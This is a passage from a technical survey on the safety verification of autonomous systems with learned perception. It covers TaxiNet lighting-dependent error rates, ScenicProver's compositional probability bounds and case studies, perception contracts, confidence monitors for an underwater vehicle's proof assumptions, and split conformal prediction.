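*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for lighting. They split Boeing's images into bright and dark, and found that TaxiNet reports the correct heading range in 91 percent of the bright images but only 54 percent of the dark ones. In bright images of an aircraft in the centre strip and heading straight, the network was correct 964 times and reported a heading to the left 44 times. In dark images of the same situation, it was correct 499 times and reported left 621 times.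 This false left reading, which starts most paths off the taxiway, therefore occurs mainly in dark images.

If half of all runs take place in the dark, the average heading error rate is 27 percent. The probability of five wrong headings in a row would be 0.16 percent if the errors were independent, but it is 1.0 percent if the light stays the same throughout each run.

Watson and colleagues then made a separate error table for each lighting condition and computed the probability of a violation over 40 steps. They assumed that the aircraft starts in the centre and heading straight with at least 90 percent probability, and that the remaining starts follow the worst possible distribution.

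| Light in steps 1–20 and 21–40 | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn anew at every step | 0.307 |

The last row corresponds to the original method, with one table for all images. Its value is close to 0.29, the average of the all-bright and all-dark rows, so clustering hardly changes the overall risk in this system. The dark runs fail so often that many of the additional errors occur in runs that would have failed anyway. A more accurate network would not have this limit, and clustering could raise its overall risk by a large factor, as in the glare example. Even here, the single figure is misleading for any particular run, because it overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and hides that more than half of the dark runs may fail.

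The pooled figure is also lower than the 46 percent that the earlier model gives for a shorter run. One likely reason is that Watson and colleagues count strip and heading errors together, so they do not have to assume the two outputs are independent.

Their method also covers light that changes in an unknown order. They look for a condition on the aircraft's position that holds before and after every 20-step period, whatever the light. If the probability of a violation in each period is at most ε, the probability of a violation over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light alone they obtain ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6 percent for ten periods. For any mixture of bright and dark they obtain ε = 0.306, and the bound reaches 84 percent after only five periods. The bound for mixed light is valid but too weak to be useful, except as a reason to use the system only in good light.

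Separate tables remove only the correlation that the chosen conditions explain. Within the dark scenario, the model still draws each estimate independently, so it does not account for a shadow or a patch of worn paint that affects twenty consecutive images. Engineers can add further conditions, but they have to identify each one and have enough images of it. The confidence intervals are also too narrow if many of the images come from the same few taxi runs.

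A new airport may also have lighting or markings that the data do not cover. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure whether an error table still applies. The method replaces each entry with a confidence interval and computes the highest violation probability that values within the intervals allow. It then uses runs collected in the new environment to compute the probability, given these data, that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new rates but weaken the safety bound. The method was tested on a simulated route-following task and a simulated car that estimates its position from images. It requires data from the new environment before the system can rely on the old guarantee there.

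### How often the monitor stops the aircraft

The error table can also show how practical the monitor from the first analysis is. In *Assumption Generation*, Păsăreanu and colleagues combined the three-strip model, the monitor and measured error rates in one Markov chain. The model checker confirmed that the monitored system never breaks a requirement. They then computed the probability of an alarm for two versions of the network, one more accurate than the other. In both cases, this probability tends to 1 as the run gets longer, but more slowly for the more accurate network.

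The limit is unsurprising, because a long enough run will almost certainly include an alarm if there is always some chance, however small, of one in the next hundred decisions. In practice, the alarm rate matters more. With the error rates listed in the study, the probability of an alarm is about 49 percent within 10 decisions and 88 percent within 30, and the average time to the first alarm is 15 decisions. The long-run rate is about 7 percent per decision. For a 99 percent chance of completing 1,000 decisions without an alarm, the rate would have to be about 0.001 percent, or 7,000 times lower.

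Within the model, every alarm is justified, because the monitor can work out the exact position and stops the system only when the next command would break a requirement. A looser monitor would be unsafe, so the alarms can become rarer only if the network or the controller improves. The coarse grid also makes the result worse than it needs to be. A wrong turn moves the aircraft one strip sideways, which is about 5.3 m with three strips and 3.2 m with five. This difference is probably the main reason why 88 percent of runs fail within 30 decisions in one model and 46 percent within 29 moves in the other, although the heading error rates are the same. The model's moves have to match the distances and times of a real aircraft before anyone uses such a number to set a limit on alarms.

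An alarm must also lead to a safe outcome. In the slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu suggests handing control to the pilot after repeated guard failures, and acknowledges that the monitor keeps the system safe by preventing it from operating. In the model, the run ends at an alarm, but a real aircraft would still be rolling. With the listed error rates, more than half of the alarms occur when the aircraft is in the right strip and heading towards the edge. The proof shows that the monitor blocks the dangerous command, but not that the pilot or the brakes can stop the aircraft in the remaining distance. Runtime assurance would also require a verified fallback, such as braking to a standstill, and an alarm raised while the aircraft is still in the recoverable set.

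## ScenicProver: joining proofs, tests and assumptions in one bound

The TaxiNet studies combine proofs about the controller and the aircraft with measurements of the network, but each combination needs a new model. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a general tool for combining the two. An engineer describes a system as components with contracts and supplies evidence for each contract. The tool returns a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement.

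ScenicProver builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes. A Scenic program might place a car of random width some distance ahead, in random weather. A simulator runs each scene and records a trace, the sequence of states from the first time step to the last. A trace satisfies a contract if, in that trace, the guarantee holds or the assumption fails.

### The same kind of result for every kind of evidence

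Every piece of evidence produces a number p at a confidence c. The evidence is sound if, with probability at least c, p is no higher than the true probability that a random trace satisfies the contract. An engineer can supply evidence in any of these ways:

- **Tests.** The tool simulates n random scenes, counts the traces that satisfy the contract, and takes the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval. This works for black boxes.
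- **Proofs.** The engineer writes a proof in Lean 4, a language whose checker verifies every step. An accepted proof gives p = 1 at any confidence, and a rejected one gives p = 0. The component has to be written in a small part of Scenic, mostly arithmetic, minima and maxima.
- **Assumptions.** The engineer enters p and c directly, for instance from a manufacturer's data sheet. The tool has no way to check them.

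ScenicProver outputs an assurance case, a tree that traces the final bound back to the proofs, tests and assumptions behind it. Readers can see which entries are marked "Assumed".

### The composition rule

Suppose one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂. Their composition can fail only in a trace where at least one of them fails. By the union bound, the probability of such a trace is at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), so the composition holds with probability at least

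1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This is true only if both bounds are correct. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both bounds are correct with probability at least c₁c₂, which is the confidence of the combined bound.

The combined bound subtracts each contract's shortfall from 100 percent, so it soon falls to zero when many weak contracts are combined. Ten contracts at 99 percent give a bound of 90 percent, fifty give 50 percent, and a hundred give zero. If failures were independent, a hundred such contracts would all hold in about 37 percent of traces, but the tool rightly does not rely on independence, because one rainstorm can disturb several sensors at once.

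Proved contracts have p = 1 and do not lower the system bound, so a system can have many components as long as few of them depend on measurement. For a system bound of 99.9 percent, ten measured contracts would need 99.99 percent each on average. At 99.9 percent confidence, that takes about 69,000 runs per contract without a violation.

### Refinement and the weak merge

Composition often yields a contract in an awkward form, and refinement turns it into the one the engineer wants. Contract C₁ refines C₂ if the assumption of C₂ implies that of C₁ and every trace that satisfies C₁ also satisfies C₂. The bound for C₁ then applies unchanged to C₂. For example, a contract that limits a distance error to 0.1 m refines one that limits it to 0.5 m. A companion tool, Pacti, carries out many of these operations automatically, and where it can't, the engineer supplies a Lean proof.

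Vin and colleagues introduce an operation, the weak merge, for a component that has a proof for some conditions and only tests for the rest. If the two contracts have assumptions A₁ and A₂ and guarantees G₁ and G₂, the merged contract assumes A₁ or A₂ and guarantees G₁ or G₂. When the guarantees differ, the merged guarantee can be too weak to use, because the engineer does not learn which of the two holds. In both of the paper's case studies the two guarantees are the same, so merging does not weaken them.

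Let s be the probability that A₁ holds. If the first contract holds with probability at least p₁ in those conditions and the second with probability at least p₂ in all others, the merged contract holds with probability at least

s·p₁ + (1 − s)·p₂.

This is an average, so it avoids the subtraction in the composition rule. The tool does not need the value of s. It draws random scenes as usual, counts each scene in the proved region as a pass without simulating it, and simulates the others. If 350 of 1,000 scenes fall in the proved region, 650 simulations give a sample of 1,000. The tool can skip simulations only if it can determine from the starting scene which region applies, which is easy for weather but hard for something that develops during the run.

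### Emergency braking with a proved filter

In the first case study, a car must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. It measures the gap with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the readings. The safety argument has four steps.

1. The measured gap is within 0.1 m of the true gap, and the speedometer is exact.
2. Whenever the measured gap is at most a buffer distance plus 0.1 m, a safety filter commands full braking.
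3. Full braking reduces the speed by 0.9 m per time step until the car stops.
4. Together, these contracts keep the true gap above 5 m.

The filter in step 2 is the runtime assurance layer, represented in the argument by one contract with a Lean proof. Its extra 0.1 m covers the measurement error that step 1 allows. The controller behind the filter is a conventional feedback controller with an empty contract, so engineers could replace it with a neural network and keep the proof. They would have to repeat the perception tests if the new controller took the car into different situations.

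Step 3 is an assumption, entered as 99 percent at 99.9 percent confidence. Step 4 is another Lean proof. It involves products of variables, which no algorithm can handle in general. The proof assumes that the car starts at rest outside the buffer distance and that neither car ever slows by more than 0.9 m per step.

The tool tests only the gap measurement in step 1. Vin and colleagues assume that manufacturers guarantee the radar to within 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser to the same accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 m of the true gap, so the median is too, even if the camera is wrong. Both conditions hold in about 35 percent of the scenes, so the tool spends its whole testing budget on the other 65 percent.

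In eight hours it ran 4,177 simulations there, which gave a bound of 93.34 percent. Merging this with the guaranteed region raised the bound to 95.59 percent. Composing the result with the brakes gives a bound of 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59 percent, at a confidence of 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8 percent. The table compares this with a baseline that does not use the sensor guarantees.

| Testing time | Baseline | With sensor guarantees |
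|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27.9% | 49.1% |
| 15 minutes | 82.6% | 93.3% |
| 1 hour | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% |

### What the braking baseline measured

In the assurance case that Vin and colleagues print, the baseline tests only perception, over all conditions, and then uses the same proved filter and assumed brakes as the improved version, although they describe it as testing the system "as a monolith". Its figure is 92.55 + 99 − 100 = 91.55 percent. A test of the whole car would have counted as failures only the runs in which the gap fell to 5 m or less. The baseline counts every run in which the measured gap was off by more than 0.1 m, including harmless errors that make the car brake early. The assumption about the brakes also lowers its figure by one percentage point. The comparison therefore does not show that the compositional argument beats testing the whole car,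 which might have given a higher bound than either version.

The test counts also give reason to doubt that the sensor guarantees held in the simulator. In the baseline, perception failed in 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1 percent. If the guarantees had held, all these failures would have come from the untrusted 65 percent of conditions, and the failure rate there would have been above 9 percent. But when the tool tested only those conditions, perception failed in 197 of 3,643 valid runs, or 5.4 percent. The gap between the expected and observed rates is far larger than chance would produce, and both campaigns used the same scene description, according to the logs.

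This discrepancy accounts for most of the reported gain. If the baseline had the same number of runs but the 3.6 percent overall failure rate that the improved version implies, its perception bound would have been about 95.4 percent. The extra runs that the weak merge counts as passes would then account for only 0.2 of the three percentage points. The simulated radar or laser may break its guarantee in some of the trusted scenes. If so, the tool counted some runs as passes that would have failed, and 94.59 percent may be too high even for the simulator. The sensors may also have differed between the two campaigns. Vin and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

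### A drone between a wall and the ground

The second case study has a cleaner comparison. An inspection drone must stay more than 1 m from a wall and the floor of its flight corridor, and must keep approaching them while far away. It estimates its position separately by satellite navigation and from camera images and motion sensors, then uses the smaller of the two resulting distances to each surface.

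A filter then limits the approach speed in m/s to the measured distance in metres minus 3.2, with a cap of 2 m/s towards the wall and 1.5 m/s towards the floor. At 4.2 m from the wall the limit is 1 m/s, and at 3.2 m it is zero. This is the barrier condition from the earlier filters with h = distance − 3.2 and k = 1, and Lean proofs establish it for both directions. The 3.2 m distance exceeds the required clearance by 2.2 m to leave room for wind and sensor error.

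Vin and colleagues assume that both position estimates are accurate to 0.3 m when satellite reception is good and the horizontal wind is at most 6 m/s. They also make an assumption about how the drone responds to commands in limited wind. From these assumptions, they prove the requirement for about 53 percent of the scenes.

Here the baseline does test the whole drone. It ran 1,752 simulations without a violation, which supports a bound of 99.61 percent at 99.9 percent confidence. The compositional version ran 1,738 simulations, also without a violation, and counted another 1,980 scenes as proved, for a total of 3,718 passes. That total supports a bound of 99.81 percent at the same confidence. The bound on the violation probability roughly halved, from 0.39 to 0.19 percent, because the sample roughly doubled.

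### Replacing tests with guarantees

The drone's gain depends on the assumed guarantees being almost perfect. The tested bound in the uncertain conditions is 99.60 percent, so its average with the guaranteed region beats the baseline only if the requirement holds in more than about 99.6 percent of runs in that region. Supporting that figure by tests would take about 1,800 runs without a failure, nearly as many as the tool skipped. The method therefore shifts much of the testing to whoever provides the guarantees. This can still be worthwhile, since a manufacturer tests a sensor once for many customers, but the eight-hour budget does not include that work.

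Vin and colleagues call their assumptions reasonable and argue that outside testing could establish the figure for the brakes. They also note that the assurance case records where each claim comes from. This makes a doubtful guarantee easy to find, but the bound stays the same until someone replaces the assumed value. Tests inside the trusted region would be a useful check, and they seem necessary given the braking counts.

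The tool also assumes that all pieces of evidence are independent, but without this assumption the union bound still gives 99.8 percent confidence for the braking car. That figure does not account for the possibility that the radar model is wrong, which would make every simulation misleading.

The bounds also apply only to finite runs. In ScenicProver's logic, "always" means until the last step of the trace. If the braking contract fails in at most 5.41 percent of runs, the lower bound on the probability that it holds for ten runs in a row is only about 46 percent.

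The contract also counts as satisfied when its assumption fails, for instance when the car ahead hits an obstacle and stops faster than normal braking allows. If the assumption holds in 98 percent of runs, the car actually keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 + 98 − 100 = 92.59 percent.

### From the simulator to the world

Vin and colleagues state in a footnote that testing is sound for the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The gap is wide in the braking study, where the sensors are short formulas. The camera, for example, returns the true distance plus a little random noise. No neural network processes images in this study, so it shows how the tool would treat a learned component but doesn't test one. The tool can also use the more realistic sensors that some simulators provide.

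If no event's probability differs by more than d between simulated and real runs, moving to the real world lowers the bound by at most d. For the drone, d would have to be well below 0.19 percentage points for the bound to keep its value, and nobody can determine d from the simulator alone. Engineers could instead establish the same bound directly from about 3,700 failure-free flights under real conditions, but they used simulation to avoid those flights.

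Contracts help by dividing the gap into parts. The braking car's perception contract compares a measured distance with a true one, so engineers can test it on recordings from a real car with an accurate reference sensor, without risking a collision. They can test the brakes on a track. The proofs about the filter and the median apply to the real car if its software matches the code that Lean checked. This division would not work for the drone scenes outside the proved region, where the evidence consists of simulations of the whole drone.

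### Earlier probabilistic contracts

Researchers added probability to contracts long before ScenicProver. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) lets some input variables behave randomly and others arbitrarily, and shows that engineers can still analyse the system's reliability part by part. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) puts probabilities in the assumptions and guarantees themselves. Most such constraints have no exact formula, so the paper replaces them with stricter ones that an optimiser can handle.

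Hampus and Nyberg, in *Formally Verifying Decompositions of Stochastic Specifications* (2024), explain that industry needs this because many safety requirements limit the probability of an undesired event within a certain time. In related work, they give the example of a system whose probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours must be below 0.05. Their framework defines how to compose such specifications and how to check that the specifications of the parts imply that of the whole. Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues study probabilistic contracts for intelligent systems in *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025).

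ScenicProver's contracts contain no probabilities. Each trace either satisfies a contract or does not, and the probability and confidence are attached to the evidence for the contract. This makes it easy to combine a Lean proof with a batch of simulations, since both produce the same kind of number. But an engineer cannot write a guarantee such as "the sensor fails in at most one reading in a thousand" as a contract, because it describes many traces. Hampus and Nyberg's specifications can express such limits directly.

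### Perception contracts

Another line of research asks how wrong a perception system may be before the controller becomes unsafe. Astorga and colleagues developed this idea in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023). As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it, a perception contract is a map M that assigns a set of possible perception outputs to each true state. It has to meet two conditions for a chosen range of environments and a set R of safe states:

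- In every state in R, the actual output of the perception system lies in M.
- If the controller receives any output in M, the system stays in R.

Together, these conditions imply that a system starting in R never leaves it. The braking car's perception contract has the same form, with M containing every distance within 0.1 m of the true gap. ScenicProver measures how often a run meets the first condition, while a perception contract requires it in every state and environment covered. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. For a black box, the evidence for the first condition comes from measurements, as it does for the error bound in *GUARDIAN*.

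Choosing M is hard. A large set is more likely to contain the network's outputs but may include some that would make the controller unsafe. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use both the data and the safety requirement to adjust the contract. They apply their algorithm to an aircraft landing by camera (6 state variables) and a drone flying through a series of gates (12 state variables). The algorithm finds states and environments in which the system is safe, as well as conditions that could make it unsafe, such as a low sun. ScenicProver's weak merge needs this kind of division between trusted and untrusted conditions, but engineers have to supply it themselves.

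A perception contract maps from the true state, which the controller does not know during operation. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reverses the map and assigns an error bound to each perceived value. A filter could then use a larger margin where perception is less accurate, instead of the fixed 0.1 m used for the braking car. The inverse contract is learned from data, and its developers measured its error under conditions not in the training data. If its bound is too small for the current conditions, the filter's margin will be too small, so the safety argument needs separate evidence about the learned bound.

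## An underwater vehicle that checks the assumptions of its own proof

Engineers compute a bound like ScenicProver's before deployment, and it doesn't change if one of its assumptions later fails. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a three-step method for checking the assumptions while the system runs.

1. Prove that the closed loop is safe under explicitly stated assumptions.
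2. Attach a monitor to each assumption. Its output is a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the assumption holds.
3. Combine the scores into one estimate of the probability that the proof still applies.

Ruchkin and colleagues call these scores confidences. Each score describes a single moment in operation, unlike the confidence of a statistical bound. If the combined score falls too low, the system can switch to a fallback controller or ask a human for help.

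A yes-or-no check, like the monitor built from TaxiNet's weakest assumption, is enough if the monitor can observe every quantity in the condition. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives such checks directly from a proof. In one example, a car's position p must stay above zero, so a black-box controller may set any velocity v with p + Tv > 0, where T is the time until the next decision. An underwater vehicle has only noisy estimates of its position, so its monitors must use probabilities.

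### The vehicle and its six assumptions

*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, describes an underwater vehicle from a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The vehicle must follow a pipeline on the sea floor and avoid obstacles without losing the pipeline. One learned component uses a forward sonar to detect obstacles and estimate their distance and size. Another uses a side sonar to estimate the vehicle's distance and heading relative to the pipeline. A neural network turns these estimates into commands.

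A tool called Verisig can analyse the controller network together with the equations of motion, but the network that detects the pipeline is too complex to include. The proof therefore relies on assumptions, including these six:

1. The vehicle is in a state for which the verification succeeded.
2. It responds to commands as the equations predict, within an error bound.
3. The estimated distance to an obstacle is accurate to within a bound.
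4. The estimated distance and heading relative to the pipeline are accurate to within a bound.
5. The obstacle detector misses no obstacle.
6. The obstacle detector raises no false alarm.

The proof needs only some of these assumptions at any given moment. It needs 1, 2, 4 and 5 while the detector reports no obstacle, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 while the detector reports one. (The formula printed in the paper swaps 5 and 6, but the explanation beside it matches the version given here.) Leaving out irrelevant assumptions prevents needless alarms. If each assumption holds independently with probability 0.95, all six hold with probability 0.74, but the four needed when no obstacle is reported hold with probability 0.81.

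### How the two tested monitors work

The experiments use a simpler setup with the neural controller but no obstacles, and formulas replace the learned detectors. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about monitoring learned perception. Two assumptions remain, one about the vehicle's state and one about its model.

For the first, Ruchkin and colleagues divided the possible states into small boxes and ran the verifier on each. The boxes that passed form the proved region. During operation, a particle filter keeps many guesses of the vehicle's distance and heading. It updates each guess using the equations of motion and gives more weight to guesses that match the sonar readings. The score is the share of the total weight inside the proved region.

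The second monitor uses a tool from *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) that tries random values of the model's unknown parameters, looking for one that reproduces the latest observations within a tolerance. Finding one proves that the observations are consistent with the model. If a value fails, the tool can also rule out nearby values, because the model's output can change by at most L times the change in the parameters. In *ModelGuard*'s own test on the vehicle, L was 64 and the tolerance was 0.19. If the output for a sampled value differs from the observations by 0.83, which is 0.64 more than the tolerance, every value within 0.64/64 = 0.01 of it fails too, which rules out up to 0.4 percent of that model's parameter space.

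Ruchkin and colleagues set the score to 1 after a match and otherwise to the share of the parameter space that was ruled out. A larger share is evidence against the assumption, so the score should presumably be one minus that share.

Carpenter and colleagues found matches in less than half a second, but ruling out most of the space took too long to do during operation. They suggest treating a model as suspect if no match appears quickly. Their test also shows that a damaged vehicle can still match the model. The tool matched 21 of the 36 recordings, and half of the 36 came from a vehicle with a damaged fin, so at least three of the matches did too.

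The two monitors are not fully separate, because the particle filter also relies on the equations of motion. If a fin sticks, the second assumption fails and the first monitor's score becomes less reliable.

### What a calibrated score means

A monitor is calibrated if its scores match how often the assumption holds. For example, the assumption should hold in about 90 percent of the moments scored 0.9. Raw scores are rarely calibrated, so Ruchkin and colleagues adjust them with Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to recorded scores and outcomes. One such curve takes the square root of the odds. A raw score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, so the adjusted score is 0.75.

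They measure the remaining error in three ways. Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 half the time, and the assumption holds in 85 percent of those cases. The other half of the time it outputs 0.6, and the assumption holds in 70 percent of those cases.

- The expected calibration error is the average gap, (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075.
- The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 0.10.
- The conservative calibration error is the largest overestimate, 0.05. It ignores the underestimate at 0.6, since a false alarm is safe.

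A calibrated monitor can still be useless. If an assumption holds 80 percent of the time, a monitor that always outputs 0.8 has no calibration error but never gives a warning. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also measure how well the monitor's scores separate safe moments from unsafe ones.

Distribution shift can also make the calibration inaccurate. If the water becomes murkier than in the recordings, a score of 0.9 may no longer correspond to a 90 percent probability.

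### Combining scores of 0.9 and 0.8

Suppose the two scores are 0.9 and 0.8, and both are correct. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Without assuming independence, ScenicProver's composition rule still gives a probability of at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.70, which occurs when the two assumptions never fail together. The probability is at most 0.80, which occurs when the first assumption fails only when the second does too. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which certifies chains of software agents, uses this range, known as the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, to avoid assuming independence.

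Ruchkin and colleagues caution that treating two assumptions as independent may not be conservative if they can fail from the same cause. When both assumptions have to hold, however, a common cause means that the product of their probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold, which is a safe error. The caution does apply to redundant sensors, where only one has to work. If two sensors each work with probability 0.9, the probability that at least one works is 0.99 if they fail independently, but only 0.90 if they always fail together.

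Even the lower limit of 0.70 requires each score to be correct across the moments when the two scores occur together. Suppose the first monitor outputs 0.9 in 1,000 moments and its assumption fails in 100 of them, which matches the score. If all 100 failures fall within the 200 of those moments when the second monitor outputs 0.8, the first assumption holds in only half of the 200. The probability that both assumptions hold is then at most 0.5, although each monitor is calibrated on its own.

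The study compares five ways to combine scores:

- The product gives 0.72 in this example.
- The squared product gives 0.52 and is deliberately cautious.
- A weighted average gives something between 0.8 and 0.9. If both scores are correct, it can never be below the true probability, so it tends to be overconfident.
- Logistic regression learns a formula from recordings of both monitors.
- Sequential Bayes learns how the scores are distributed when the assumptions hold, then updates its estimate over time.

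The last two need recordings in which all the monitors ran together. The first three let separate teams build and calibrate their monitors independently.

### Bounds on the combined error

For the product of two monitors, Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the expected calibration error is at most

max(4e₁e₂, s₁s₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are the monitors' maximum calibration errors and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of their scores. The theorem has three further conditions:

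- Among moments with the same combined score, the two assumptions are independent.
- Once a monitor's own score is known, the combined score adds no information about its assumption. This excludes the example with 200 moments.
- Fixing the combined score does not increase the variance of either monitor's score.

With maximum errors of 0.02 and standard deviations of 0.1, the bound on calibration error is about 0.05. The vehicle's monitors had maximum errors of 0.41 and 0.32, which put the bound above 0.85, although the measured calibration error was 0.109. Calibration error cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives almost no assurance for this vehicle, and the evidence for its calibration comes from the measurements.

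A second theorem relates the score to safety. If the proof is correct, the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the score can't overestimate the probability of safety by more than it overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold. It can underestimate the probability of safety, because the system may stay safe after an assumption fails. The expected error grows by at most the probability of staying safe in that case.

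### Results for the vehicle and a second system

Ruchkin and colleagues ran the vehicle 194 times in a detailed simulator and evaluated 3,880 moments. The vehicle started 12 to 22 m from the pipeline and headed towards it. A moment counted as safe if the vehicle stayed between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Some runs began outside the proved region, and each had a 33 percent chance of a stuck fin.

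The second system was the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to gain speed on one slope to climb the other. The car had to reach the top within 110 steps. One assumption concerned its starting position and sensor errors, and the other was that its behaviour matched a model with the gentler of two slopes. The test had 2,002 runs.

The table shows how well each method predicted safety. Ranking is the probability that a random safe moment gets a higher score than a random unsafe one, so guessing gives 0.5. A negative overestimate means the scores were too low throughout.

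| Method | Vehicle: expected error | Vehicle: largest overestimate | Vehicle: ranking | Car: expected error | Car: largest overestimate | Car: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 |
| Product | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 |
| Squared product | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.784 |
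| Weighted average | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.742 |
| Logistic regression | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.917 | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.760 |

Every combination ranked moments better than either monitor alone. For the car, the product also roughly halved the expected error. For the vehicle, the product's expected error was almost the same as the state monitor's, and the difference was well within the variation between random splits of the data. The weighted average was overconfident in both systems.

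The errors are large for a safety system. With an overestimate of 0.184, moments scored at 0.9 might be safe only 72 percent of the time. A score with errors this large can't distinguish a violation probability of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent.

Engineers can penalise overconfidence more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's overestimates but raised its expected error from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, the largest overestimate hardly changed, because the model monitor became more overconfident at scores above 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the scores as an early warning instead of as the final test of safety.

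The vehicle also needs a response that still works after a warning. If a stuck fin invalidates the equations of motion, it also invalidates any proof that the fallback is safe if that proof uses them. The vehicle would then need a fallback that works without the fin, such as floating to the surface.

### When a broken assumption is harmless

A proof may cover only some of the situations in which a system is safe. Suppose the assumptions hold 80 percent of the time and the system also stays safe in half of the remaining cases. It is then safe 90 percent of the time, but even perfect monitors of the assumptions would give an average score of 0.8. This gap was small in the experiments, since the vehicle stayed safe in only 6 percent of the cases where the assumptions failed, and the car in 18 percent. Ruchkin and colleagues had extended their models step by step to cover more of the safe behaviour,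 but this becomes harder as a system grows.

*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by estimating safety directly. Before deployment, a model checker computes the probability of staying safe for the next ten steps from every state of a simplified model. During operation, the monitor averages these values over the states the system might be in, weighted by how likely each state is. If there is a 70% chance that the system is in a state with a value of 0.99 and a 30% chance that it is in one with a value of 0.80, the estimate is 0.933.

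For two simulated water tanks, the table had 51,005 entries and took about 24 hours to compute on a large server. The expected calibration error was 0.0025 and the ranking score 0.867. Only 74 of 500 runs failed, so roughly 97 percent of moments were safe, and even a monitor that always output 0.97 would have been well calibrated. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that their monitor doesn't overestimate safety if the simplified model doesn't overestimate it and the state estimates are calibrated. They can only test the first condition, not prove it, because the model's perception errors come from simulation data.

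### Assumptions that nobody listed

The underwater vehicle has no monitor for an assumption missing from its list. For example, neither of its two monitors checks whether software runs on time, and the SOTER drone crashed 34 times because its operating system ran the fallback too late. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. The papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly.

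Ruchkin and colleagues argue that their method doesn't need a complete list of things that can go wrong. This is partly true, because the model monitor can detect a stuck fin, a strong current or any other fault that changes how the vehicle moves, but it can't detect a fishing net until the vehicle touches it. The scores also describe only whether the assumptions have held so far, so they don't rule out a fin sticking a second later.

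Another approach needs no list of assumptions. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) predicts directly from camera images whether, for instance, a racing car will stay on the track for the next five seconds. The follow-up, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), uses conformal prediction to bound the calibration error. On three test systems, its 95 percent bounds contained more than 95 percent of the measured errors. But because no proof supports the predictions, the safety argument depends entirely on future images resembling the recorded ones.

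## Conformal prediction: monitors with a stated error rate

Ruchkin and colleagues could discover only by testing that the underwater vehicle's combined scores overestimated safety by up to 18 percentage points. Conformal prediction lets engineers choose a monitor's error rate in advance. They record a predictor's errors in past runs and compute a threshold that the next run's error will stay below with a chosen probability. The predictor can be a black box, and its errors can follow any distribution.

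### From recorded errors to a threshold

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, concentrate on the split version of the method because it is cheap to compute. Engineers train the predictor on one part of their data and keep the rest for calibration. For each of n calibration runs, they compute a score that is larger the worse the prediction was. They also choose δ, the accepted probability that a new run's score exceeds the threshold. They then sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold C, where

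k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up.

The proof assumes only that the n calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It is at most C exactly when it takes one of the first k places, which has probability k/(n + 1). This probability is at least 1 − δ by the choice of k, and ties can only raise it.

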